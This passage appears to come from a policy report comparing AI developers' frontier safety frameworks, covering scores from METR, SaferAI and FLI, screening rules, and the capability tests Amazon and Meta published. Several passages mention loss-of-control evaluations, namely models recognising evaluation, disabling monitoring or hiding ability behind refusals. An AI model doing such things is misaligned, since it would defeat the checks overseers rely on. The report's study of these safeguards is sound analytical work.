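METR also lists the dangers each framework covers. All three safety-adjacent labs cover the automation of AI research, in which a model speeds up the development of more powerful models. Only three of the nine late adopters (Amazon, Magic and Microsoft) covered it by name in December 2025, although Naver and xAI covered loss of control more generally. Meta's and G42's frameworks dealt only with cyberattacks and biological threats, plus chemical ones in Meta's case. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group,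 lists autonomy beside CBRN and cyber threats as a risk that warrants inclusion, but notes that methods of assessing it are still evolving.

METR records whether an element is present, so a weak version counts as much as a strong one. For example, one passage it quotes for G42 calls for "strict, proactive measures" when a model "could facilitate biological security threats", which many useful biology programs could do. G42's separate definition, about someone with introductory biology experience, is much more specific, but either passage would count as a threshold in METR's table.

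### SaferAI's scores

A study from SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses companies' AI risk management, measures how complete and firm the promises are. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from a risk-management model that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to four areas:

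- risk identification, which covers known dangers, unknown dangers and the ways in which each could cause harm
- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers tolerable levels of risk and the thresholds for a model's abilities and safeguards
- risk treatment, which covers the safeguards themselves and continued monitoring
- risk governance, which covers who decides, who checks and what the company tells the public.

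A company could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) on each criterion. Commitments worded "we will" scored higher than those worded "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The table also includes the scores for risk analysis and evaluation, because that area covers thresholds. The group averages are simple means of the companies' published scores.

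| Company | Group | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety-adjacent lab | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | Safety-adjacent lab | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | Late adopter | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | Late adopter | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | Safety-adjacent lab | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | Late adopter | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | Late adopter | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | Late adopter | 16% | 21% |
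| Nvidia | Late adopter | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | Late adopter | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | Late adopter | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | Late adopter | 8% | 5% |
| Average of 3 | Safety-adjacent labs | 29% | 23% |
| Average of 9 | Late adopters | 16% | 15% |

The safety-adjacent labs' average is nearly twice that of the late adopters. Three companies picked at random from the 12 would average 29% or more only about one time in 73, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

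The gap separates Anthropic and OpenAI from the rest, though, more than it separates the safety-adjacent labs from the late adopters. Anthropic and OpenAI score about ten points higher than G42, which is third. Google DeepMind adopted its framework early and has close ties to safety researchers, but it is fifth, 13 points behind OpenAI and only two ahead of Microsoft and Amazon.

Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta committed more explicitly to working out how a catastrophe could happen and to monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A one-point lead on a subjective scale is not meaningful, but the scores do suggest that a late adopter could write a framework as specific as one from a lab that had worked on dangerous capabilities for much longer.

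G42's 24% is less convincing evidence because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose. Even if they scored G42 impartially, SaferAI probably recommended the practices that its ratings reward. G42's best area is governance, where its 38% is second only to Anthropic's 49%. Excluding G42 lowers the late adopters' average only from about 16% to 15%, so the conflict of interest hardly affects the comparison between the groups. But without G42, the claim that a late adopter overtook Google DeepMind depends on Meta's one-point lead.

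The gap also varies by area. It is largest in risk treatment, where the safety-adjacent labs average 35% and the late adopters 16%. It is smallest in risk analysis and evaluation, where the averages are 23% and 15%, and where Meta scores almost as high as OpenAI and higher than Anthropic. The gap there is small partly because the safety-adjacent labs also score poorly. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

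Two late adopters scored highest on risk modelling, which means tracing the steps by which a model could contribute to a disaster. Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, while the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Meta's framework names specific outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to each, so its tests have a clearer purpose than tests chosen only because a benchmark exists.

A company that copied the best existing practice for every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most late adopters could therefore raise their scores substantially by copying text their competitors have already published.

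#### What the scores leave out

The scores are low partly because the standard is aspirational. Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, often after accidents, while the oldest of these frameworks dates from 2023. The scores are more useful for comparing companies than as percentages, since a score of 18% does not mean that a company is doing 18% of what is possible today.

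Stelling and colleagues also scored only what companies wrote. A careful company with a brief policy can therefore score below a careless one with a long policy. The researchers did not judge whether a promised process would work, so a company could score well for having a threshold even if it set the threshold too high for a dangerous model to reach. Evaluators can also disagree about how much credit a vague passage deserves, although the researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores so that others can check them.

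Meta matched Google DeepMind in what its written framework promised, but broader assessments suggest that it is well behind in practice. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Such assessments also consider published research and test reports, where Google DeepMind is stronger.

#### Does xAI have thresholds?

METR credits xAI with capability thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues note that the company's final framework removed the specific thresholds in its draft. The two accounts are compatible because METR's December table, which covers the final version, records only whether an element is present, and that version's introduction still promises "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" that xAI "may utilize".

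However, a quantitative threshold could limit how often a finished model answers forbidden questions, rather than whether it has a dangerous ability. A company can meet that limit by training the model to refuse, but a capability threshold would still apply to such a model.

Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds in evaluations. xAI published the final framework the following month without those thresholds. The timing does not show why xAI removed them, but a reader of the final version could not tell that a released model had exceeded thresholds the company once proposed.

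### Did the 2026 revisions narrow the gap?

They narrowed it for Meta and, to a lesser extent, Microsoft. For Amazon and Nvidia there is no good evidence of a change.

The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute, whose July 2026 index includes a separate grade for safety frameworks. Seven reviewers considered each company's evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The index does not cover Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia or G42, so it cannot show whether late adopters as a group have caught up.

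Meta's grade is just one step below Google DeepMind's. The reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate, and criticised it for not disclosing thresholds. They considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, citing its definitions, thresholds and risk levels. But they found that companies rarely set quantitative thresholds, which leaves outsiders unsure what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

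The reviewers found some of xAI's threat modelling and thresholds useful. But the framework does not name a decision-maker or an oversight body, and the reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". They gave xAI a D, only one step above Zhipu's D-. Zhipu has no framework but earned some credit for signing safety commitments and having a dedicated safety team. They gave Mistral, another signatory without a framework, an F.

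Meta made the most substantial revision. Its new framework, published in April 2026, adds loss of control to its two existing areas of risk, with scenarios in which the company can no longer evaluate a model before release or monitor it in use. Meta will look at whether a model can, among other things, do AI research autonomously, recognise when it is being evaluated, and disable monitoring systems. The addition closes the largest gap in coverage between Meta's original framework and those of the safety-adjacent labs.

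Meta also changed the main test for its thresholds from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to whether it could "substantially contribute" to one. The new test is stricter because more models would meet it, although the critical level keeps "uniquely enable" as one of two alternatives. Like "significant" and "meaningful", "substantially" has no numerical definition.

Meta added more detail on testing and reporting too. It promises a preparedness report for each frontier model release, with evaluation results, the methods and time testers used to elicit the model's abilities, and comparisons with human experts where available. It will assess the model together with the tools and supporting software planned for its release, and assign a risk level before adding safeguards. A new Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for this work. Governance was Meta's weakest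 area in SaferAI's study, at 15%, and these changes might well raise that score in a new assessment. The same revision also loosened Meta's promise to stop development.

Microsoft's revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) improved the process more than the thresholds. It contains the same CBRN table as the original. It adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities that Microsoft promises to track, but sets no thresholds for either, and Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for them.

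The new text on identifying risks is more useful. Microsoft now promises to model how each dangerous capability could cause harm, considering particular attackers and the technical obstacles they would face. It also promises to search for unfamiliar risks through open-ended red-teaming. SaferAI had given Microsoft 7% for risk identification, the joint lowest score, apparently based on the 2025 text. Microsoft also now specifies that internal experts independent of the team developing a model will decide whether to involve outside testers.

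Microsoft's revised framework keeps its screening rule but changes which models it covers. The initial check now applies to every model that falls under the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York, and to models that Microsoft has fine-tuned heavily, including other companies' models. That should mean more models are screened. But the revision drops the footnote that defined "frontier capabilities", so it is less clear which of those models will go on to the deeper tests. Microsoft says in its change log that the three sets of rules prompted the update.

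Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year but does not appear to have published a revised version. A review need not lead to changes, and the original was already one of the more complete frameworks. But it still has only one threshold for each danger and no commitment to halt development. The latest evidence on Nvidia is METR's table from December 2025, in which the company's framework lacked four of the five elements most closely tied to testing.

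The leaders' frameworks have also changed since SaferAI scored them. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the danger more closely. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has lower warning levels, called "tracked" capability levels, which should prompt staff to act before a model reaches a "critical" level. OpenAI had not revised its framework by early June 2026, so Meta and Microsoft have had more opportunity to catch up with OpenAI than with Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

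## Does a framework without usable thresholds count as adopting capability testing?

A company has adopted capability testing, at least on paper, only if it commits to test for a dangerous ability when some stated condition is met. Several late adopters don't meet that standard. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia published frameworks without capability thresholds, and IBM and Samsung published something other than a framework. Microsoft, Magic and G42 have thresholds. But a company with thresholds can still put off testing, perhaps forever, through a screening rule, which is a condition (often a general benchmark score) that a model must meet before the company runs its capability tests.

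### Frameworks about other risks

Cohere sells language models to businesses and governments, and its framework covers the harms that matter most to those customers. It gives four examples and rates each for a business setting.

| Possible harm | Cohere's example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outputs | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
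| Child sexual abuse material | Someone asks a writing assistant for such stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Someone asks for code to use in cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

Cohere's framework sets no threshold for biological or nuclear weapons, or for models that act autonomously. It mentions such thresholds only as an approach other companies take. When announcing the framework, Cohere (2025) wrote, "We are not focused on speculative risks", and presented it as part of the company's Seoul commitments.

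Instead of a threshold, Cohere has what it calls a "bright line", under which it considers a model ready to launch when tests show no significant regression from its earlier models. A capability threshold, by contrast, holds a model back for being too good at something. Suppose a new Cohere model correctly answered 70% of a set of questions about growing viruses, up from 40% for its predecessor. That rise might stop the launch under a capability threshold, but under Cohere's bright line it would count, if anything, as an improvement.

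Cohere's main argument is that research on biological risk looks at access to information, ignores the other steps needed to make a weapon, and does not systematically compare language models with the internet. This was a respectable position in early 2025. Even the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described the choice of baseline as an open question, and Anthropic later found its own biology tests inconclusive. Cohere's customers also include banks, hospitals and public bodies, which control how their employees use software. And a tool that discriminates against job applicants harms people now, whether or not language models help anyone make a bioweapon.

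The argument is weaker as a reason for having no threshold. Cohere's table includes two harms that it considers unlikely but very severe, and a biological weapon seems to belong with them. Cohere's business model also gives it a reason to test. Some customers run its models on their own servers, where the company cannot access their data or watch for misuse, so a test before release is its last chance to find a dangerous ability.

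The evidence has also changed. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that some of its models, before safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Cohere promised to update its framework and wrote that the field needs better methods, but it didn't say what finding or level of ability would lead it to start testing.

Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere the lowest score of the 12 companies they assessed, but Cohere was candid enough that nobody who reads its framework will think it has promised to test for bioweapons. A document that lists severe risks but never explains how the company would measure them could easily give readers that impression.

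IBM's summary of its existing governance and Samsung's framework for on-device AI, which METR lists separately, match the pledge less closely. Samsung's framework covers models small enough to run on a phone, and small models are the least likely to reach a dangerous level of ability.

### Naming severe risks without a threshold

Naver, the South Korean internet company, started much closer to meeting the pledge. In August 2024, Naver (2024) defined loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species" and gave biochemical weapons as its main example of misuse. It aimed to evaluate "frontier AI" for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold.

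This timetable was fairly demanding. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are well behind the leaders, suggests full tests every six months or after a fourfold increase in effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods).

Naver's sixfold rule works only if performance is measured by something like computation. A model that scores 20% on a benchmark cannot improve sixfold, because the maximum is 100%. Naver did suggest computation as an indicator, so a model trained with six times as much computation as the last one evaluated would presumably trigger an early evaluation.

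Naver was much less clear about what the evaluation would involve. It named no test for loss of control and no result that would count as alarming. For misuse, it sorted systems by purpose (general or special) and by need for safeguards (low or high). If the need was high, Naver would hold back a general-purpose system until it had added safeguards, and would not deploy a special-purpose system at all. But it did not say how staff would measure that need. It also set no evaluation schedule for a separate class that it called "hyper-scale AI", and did not say which class its HyperCLOVA X models belonged to.

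In July 2026 Naver replaced this framework with its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which focuses on services such as search and shopping and on three values: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. The new framework drops the loss-of-control category, the quarterly evaluations and the sixfold trigger. A service now gets a full impact assessment before launch if it could seriously affect people and operates in a field that South Korean law treats as high-impact.

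Naver gave reasons for the change, as the Seoul commitments require. Its services now combine several models, some from other companies, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Edaily, a South Korean business newspaper, described a move from a "single, performance-centric standard" to one that includes context. These are good reasons to assess services as well as models, but they don't explain why Naver stopped promising to check its most capable models for loss of control.

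The chipmaker Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) also names severe risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. It sorts models into five risk categories by intended use, capabilities and autonomy. A frontier model falls into the highest, MR5, and needs a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as Nvidia's ethics committee. However, Nvidia can move a model down to MR4 by restricting it to uses in which staff have already evaluated it.

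The detailed assessment scores each hazard with a formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2, so the total ranges from 1 to 64. In Nvidia's example, disinformation scores 49 before safeguards and 5 after staff block toxic prompts, limit how often people use the model and add a hidden watermark. The formula cannot produce 49, because its two highest possible totals are 48 and 64, so the example is probably only illustrative. More seriously, Nvidia names no total at which a model would be too dangerous to release.

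Nvidia is more specific about tests than Naver or Cohere. Simkin and colleagues name WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and suggest adapting a chemistry benchmark to check whether a model can design toxic compounds. They acknowledge that few public benchmarks measure frontier risks directly, and they use human red-teaming to cover some of the gaps. But Nvidia doesn't set a score on any of these tests at which it would act.

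### Screening rules

Microsoft's rule has two stages. The first determines which models staff must run through general benchmarks. In the 2025 version, Microsoft included any model it was optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, as well as any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The 2026 version instead follows EU, California and New York law, and also covers models that Microsoft fine-tuned using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If another company made the original and Microsoft does not know how much computation went into it, the cutoff for fine-tuning is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

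In the second stage, the 2025 version required staff to test a model for dangerous abilities only if it was significantly beyond the frontier in one of six general skills, or led in at least four. Suppose the best existing models score 60% on a benchmark for each skill. A Microsoft model that scored 61% on three and 59% on the other three would skip the tests, while one that scored 61% on four would have to take them. Now suppose that a year later the leaders have reached 68% and Microsoft's next model scores 67% on everything. That model would be more capable than every model from a year earlier, including any that had to take the tests, but it would skip them because the leaders have also improved. A company that always stayed slightly behind the leaders would never have to run the tests, however capable its models became.

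Microsoft's own position makes this a real problem. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as saying that only three labs matter (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) and that "We are not one of them at the moment." He was speaking around the time Microsoft unveiled MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model. If he is right, Microsoft's models probably would not have met the 2025 definition, although one could still have made a jump in a single skill.

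METR offers a better kind of screen in its template. A company chooses scores that are comfortably below those of experts and of leading models from early 2024. If a model reaches any one of these scores, the company must start full testing. The scores do not rise when competitors improve, though the company can revise them publicly. The template leaves them blank but gives reference results:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Reference results |
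|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Questions about laboratory protocols | Human experts 79%, o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
| BioLP-Bench | Understanding of biology protocols | Average expert 38.4%, o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming, as a sign of ability in AI research | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

A company that chose 50% for ProtocolQA would have to run full tests on any model as good as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. A trigger of 45% on LiveCodeBench would require full tests of any model as good as the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By 2026, the best models were far ahead of both. MAI-Thinking-1 would very probably exceed both trigger scores, so a fixed screen would require tests of a model that Microsoft's 2025 rule might exempt.

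Under METR's template, the immediate consequences are that staff tell the chief executive and an outside auditor, and the company tests the model for hazardous abilities. If the company can't confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate, it halts frontier development.

Another kind of screen compares a new model with an already tested one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes such comparisons as common. For example, if a well-tested model scored 57% on biology benchmarks and was found safe, a company could reasonably presume that a new model scoring 45% is safe too. This presumption depends on the quality of the original tests, and it fails if the new model has had special training. Under METR's template, any model specially trained on chemical or biological data therefore goes straight to full testing.

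Magic and G42 have rules that are harder to classify. Magic promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous abilities before deploying "frontier coding models", but it had not yet described the tests. METR notes that Magic relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, which should make it easier to tell when the promise applies.

G42, which had help from METR and SaferAI, promises to evaluate models throughout their lifecycle but planned to introduce its framework in stages. It would spend the first six months on governance, basic security and defining capabilities, and start red-teaming exercises in the next six. So G42 published its thresholds before it had everything it needed to test for them.

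### When does a model count as frontier AI?

A company can also avoid testing by defining frontier AI narrowly. The Seoul commitments cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Simkin and colleagues use nearly the same definition for Nvidia but leave out "match", so a model that only equals the best existing one would count under the Seoul text but not under Nvidia's. Microsoft's 2025 definition was stricter still, unless the new model was ahead in most skills.

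Nvidia comes closest to saying that its own models cannot trigger its rules. It states that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA", but that it can apply its existing process if new abilities emerge. Until Nvidia develops frontier models, the parts of the framework written for them do not apply to anything it makes.

Even the Seoul wording has this weakness, because it defines a model by comparison with its competitors. A company two years behind the leaders in 2026 may have a model more capable than any that existed when the governments wrote the definition. If OpenAI's models were close to helping novices make biological weapons in early 2025, another company's model that reaches the same level later poses the same risk, even if it isn't close to the frontier.

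### Should these documents count?

There is a reasonable case for counting these frameworks as adoption. Testing every small model would be wasteful, as Microsoft argues, and METR's own template includes a screen to decide which models need testing, so using one is not evasive in itself. A company without frontier models can also argue that the pledge's testing promises never applied to it.

A written trigger may also matter later. A company with only weak models today can easily commit to testing stronger ones, and the commitment takes effect when its models improve. The law may then help enforce it. Stelling and colleagues note that large developers covered by California's SB 53 face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks.

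This argument only supports documents that contain a real trigger. A regulator can't fine a company for ignoring a threshold it never set, so such a law may even encourage vagueness. Naver removed its trigger after less than two years, so no future model will meet the condition, whether or not any earlier model did.

The wording of the pledge also counts against these documents, because signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks that were clear enough for someone to tell when a model had crossed them. Cohere's bright line is clear enough, but it concerns regressions from earlier models, not severe risks. Naver and Nvidia addressed severe risks but didn't say what would count as crossing a threshold.

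The strongest objection to treating these three documents as evidence that testing spread is that a company could write any of them without learning how to test for dangerous abilities. It would need no biologists to design questions, no version of the model fine-tuned to remove its refusals, and no experience judging ambiguous results. Staff who already worked on security, fairness and ordinary product testing could have written most of Cohere's framework. Companies can therefore start publishing frameworks without adopting the testing that the first frameworks were about.

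### A four-part criterion

A simple standard is to count a document as adopting capability testing on paper if it includes, at least in part, four things: a dangerous ability, a test for it, a trigger for testing or acting, and a consequence. A company can meet this standard without a frontier model or an expensive testing programme, since METR's template would pass once the company had filled in the blanks.

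The table includes xAI because its framework shows why the criterion has to include ability. According to the text METR quotes, xAI will deploy a model if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This named test has a clear trigger and consequence, but it measures refusals rather than ability. xAI gets partial credit because it also describes evaluations of dual-use abilities (those with both harmful and legitimate uses).

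| Document | Dangerous ability | Test | Trigger | Consequence | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, 2025 | No | No, tests cover other harms | No, only regressions | No | No |
| IBM | No | No | No | No | No |
| Samsung | On-device AI only | On-device AI only | On-device AI only | On-device AI only | No |
| Naver, 2024 | Partly, no level stated | No | Yes, three months or a sixfold rise | Yes, withhold deployment | No |
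| Naver, 2026 | No | No, tests cover services | No | No | No |
| Nvidia, 2025 | Partly, no level stated | Yes, including WMDP | No score stated | Partly, review and restricted access | No |
| Magic, 2024 | Yes | Partly, promised | Yes, before deploying frontier coding models | Yes | Yes |
| G42, 2025 | Yes | Partly, few details | Partly, throughout the lifecycle | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it moves with competitors | Yes | Yes |
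| Microsoft, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly, "frontier capabilities" undefined | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, 2025 | Partly, threshold measures refusals | Yes | Yes, one in 20 | Yes | Barely |

Of the companies that fail, Nvidia comes closest to passing. It names weapons risks and a relevant benchmark, and it would pass if it published a single score on that benchmark and stated how it would respond to that score. Microsoft passes, but the 2026 revision of its framework made its trigger harder to check.

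Amazon and Meta also pass, although Meta does not publish the performance levels at which it starts some of its tests. In total, six of the 17 late adopters (35%) committed on paper to capability testing, while nine (53%) published a framework. Among the 13 that signed in May 2024, seven published a framework and five committed to testing, or four without xAI.

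## Did the frameworks lead companies to run and report tests?

At least two late adopters, Amazon and Meta, have tested models against the thresholds in their own frameworks and published the results. Meta has also reported that it could not rule out that some of its models had reached a threshold. Amazon's case is better evidence that a framework changed a company's behavior, because Meta was already testing whether its models could help with weapons before it had a framework. xAI has also published test results, but it released its flagship model, Grok 4, in July 2025 without a model card.

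### Amazon's test of Nova Premier

In July 2025, five months after Amazon published its framework, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reported tests of what was then the company's most capable model. The researchers, all from Amazon, tested it against the framework's three thresholds: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. They concluded that Nova Premier was safe to release under "our commitments made at the 2025 Paris AI Safety Summit", though Amazon had made the promise at Seoul, with Paris as the deadline. No other late adopter has linked a test so directly to the pledge, and Amazon published these results almost six months before California's SB 53 took effect.

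For each threshold, Amazon combined automated benchmarks with human testing or review. It compared Nova Premier with Nova Pro, an earlier model from December 2024. A second Amazon report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), added a virology test and scores for a newer model.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
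|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP-Chem | The same for chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Correct an error in a laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench | Find and correct mistakes in biology protocols | 10% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solve problems in virology laboratory work | 15% | 30% | 29% |
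| Cybench, no guidance | Solve 40 hacking challenges | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Cybench, with guidance | The same, with help on the steps | 3 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

Nova Premier scored only slightly higher than Nova Pro on knowledge of hazardous biology and chemistry, but much higher on correcting laboratory procedures. The second improvement is more worrying because a novice can look up facts but has more trouble working out why an experiment failed. Even so, Nova Premier's 48% on ProtocolQA is below the 57% that METR's template gives for GPT-4o, a model from May 2024.

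In the hacking challenges, a model has to break into a program or decode a file to recover a hidden string. Nova Premier recovered it when the steps were simple, such as unpacking a compressed program and running it. On harder challenges, it often described the right attack but stopped before producing a working one. Amazon's security staff also tried to get the model to write malware that evades detection and to find serious flaws in old versions of open-source software. They judged that the model met the company's safety requirements.

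#### The biology review

The most informative results came from Nemesys Insights, an outside firm. It wrote 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and the delivery of biological agents, and left out any question that appeared word for word in WMDP. Three experts scored each response. The report describes the scoring only as blind, which could mean that the experts didn't know one another's scores or that they didn't know which system had produced each response.

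Nova Premier refused 17% of the 120 prompts, partly deflected another 18%, and answered the other 78 prompts directly. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts it should definitely refuse. Amazon reports this as a 61% failure rate, which implies that the experts marked about 72 prompts this way in total. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for risk (lower is safer).

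Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. Krishna and colleagues called the analysis limited and exploratory, and promised more rigorous studies of later models. They did not explain what further ability the model would have needed to cross the threshold, or describe any safeguard Amazon added because of the 44 answers.

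The review also had no comparison group. Amazon's threshold depends on uplift, which experts grading answers can only estimate.

#### METR's part

To test Nova Premier's ability to automate AI research, Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning tasks in which the model writes code, runs it and tries to improve the result. In one task, Nova Premier had to repair a damaged language model. It worked out much of the damaged model's hidden structure from error messages, but the repaired model it submitted crashed during scoring.

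Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which copies of the model worked together or competed, and used other AI models to judge their behaviour. The judge models flagged behaviour in 56 simulations, compared with 33 for Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and decided that none of it crossed a threshold.

METR reviewed these tests but did not run them. Amazon sent it complete transcripts for six RE-Bench tasks and logs from the simulations, and METR rescored the model's work by hand. It found that every solution either failed to work or performed much worse than the reference solution. It saw no sign that refusals were hiding greater ability, and judged that better prompts or modest fine-tuning would probably not change the result. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* thanks METR for feedback on the framework, so METR was reviewing results under a policy it had helped to improve.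 That gave it relevant knowledge but made it less detached than a reviewer with no part in the framework.

### How demanding was the test?

Filters were active in at least some of the tests, so Amazon probably understated what Nova Premier could do. In one hacking challenge, the model planned an attack, but a content filter stopped it before it wrote the final code. Krishna and colleagues attributed several other failures to the model's safety training, "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If they are right, the model might have solved more of the 40 challenges without that training. METR noted that filters were also running in some of its scenario tests and recommended repeating certain ones with the safeguards off.

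Testing Nova Premier with its safeguards on is a reasonable check on everyday misuse, because Amazon's customers use it that way, but it is a poor test of capability. Amazon said in its voluntary *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it uses "maximal capability assessments", but its published account of the Nova Premier tests does not fit that description.

Amazon's first report on Nova Premier also left out a relevant benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test. The model scored 30% on it, while expert virologists average 22.1% even with internet access. Amazon published that score only in January 2026. The benchmark came out in April 2025, possibly too late for the first report, but the score would have made the model look considerably more capable in biology.

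Amazon made Nova Premier generally available at the end of April 2025, about ten weeks before the full report came out, so customers were using the model before outsiders could read the evidence that it was safe. Amazon may have run the tests before the release, since it told the G7 that they were an example of its pre-deployment evaluations, but the report gives no dates for them.

It is also unclear what result would have crossed a threshold. Amazon set no failing score on any benchmark and no limit on how many dangerous questions the model could answer accurately. Even if all 78 direct answers had been complete and accurate, Amazon could have argued that they would not let a novice "reliably" make a weapon.

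A different problem with the AI research threshold is that a model reaches it only if it can replace human researchers and fully automate work on dangerous frontier models. A model that did most of that work, with a few people supervising it, would arguably stay below the threshold. Still, if Nova Premier had matched the reference solutions in RE-Bench, METR would have had trouble giving the same verdict, which could have embarrassed Amazon. Nova Premier was so far from matching those solutions that the threshold's vagueness hardly mattered.

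### Amazon's later models

Amazon also reported on its next generation of models, which suggests that the first report was not an isolated case. In a December 2025 technical document, it reported that Nova 2 Lite, Pro and Omni were below all three thresholds. It gave each threshold a single paragraph and no scores. On CBRN weapons, it wrote that the finding came from current evaluations "while we continue our assessments", so some of that work may have been unfinished.

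Amazon launched Nova 2 Lite on 2 December 2025, according to its model page. The full report followed eight weeks later, on 27 January 2026.

The 2025 biology review had grown by then into a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys ran it again and found that Nova 2 Lite gave meaningful uplift in the radiological domain by improving the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. Nemesys still judged the model to be below the overall threshold. In this case a framework led to a test, and Amazon responded to the radiological finding by strengthening its filters and monitoring for radiological topics, even though the model was below the threshold.

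The published account does not include enough detail for outsiders to check the judgement. Krishna and colleagues did not report the size of the uplift, say what the comparison group used, or explain why a meaningful uplift fell short of the "material" uplift in Amazon's threshold.

METR's review also became more informative. The 2026 report printed METR's own statement, in which METR said Amazon had provided information to help rule out severe under-elicitation. Amazon also told METR how long it might use the model internally before releasing it. METR agreed that Nova 2 Lite was below the AI research threshold, but relied mainly on transcripts and scores from Amazon rather than its own tests.

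Amazon has published less about Nova 2 Pro, the strongest model in the family, than about the cheaper Lite version. It said it tested Pro in detail and outside assessors took part, and it promised full reports as more models become generally available.

### Meta's models reached a threshold

Meta is the only late adopter known to have reported that a model reached a threshold in its framework. In April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated its new flagship model as "high risk" for chemical and biological threats before safeguards. Meta then added safeguards, judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower", and released the model in its Meta AI assistant.

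Meta found that Muse Spark did well enough in testing that the company could not rule out the model contributing substantially to one of the attack scenarios in its framework. Meta did not claim to have shown that the model could help someone carry out an attack. Anthropic had used similar reasoning when it switched on stricter safeguards in May 2025.

Meta was cautious because of Muse Spark's scores. The model got 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the expert average, and 87.3% on ProtocolQA, compared with 79% for human experts according to METR's template. Meta also wrote tests based on specific obstacles to making and using a weapon. Muse Spark scored 66.7% on the chemical tests, 50% on the biological tests and 92% on the tests for carrying out an operation. One of three open-weight models scored 56.3% on the biological tests, higher than Muse Spark. A company that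 measured risk only against what was already available could have used that result to avoid the high rating, but Meta did not.

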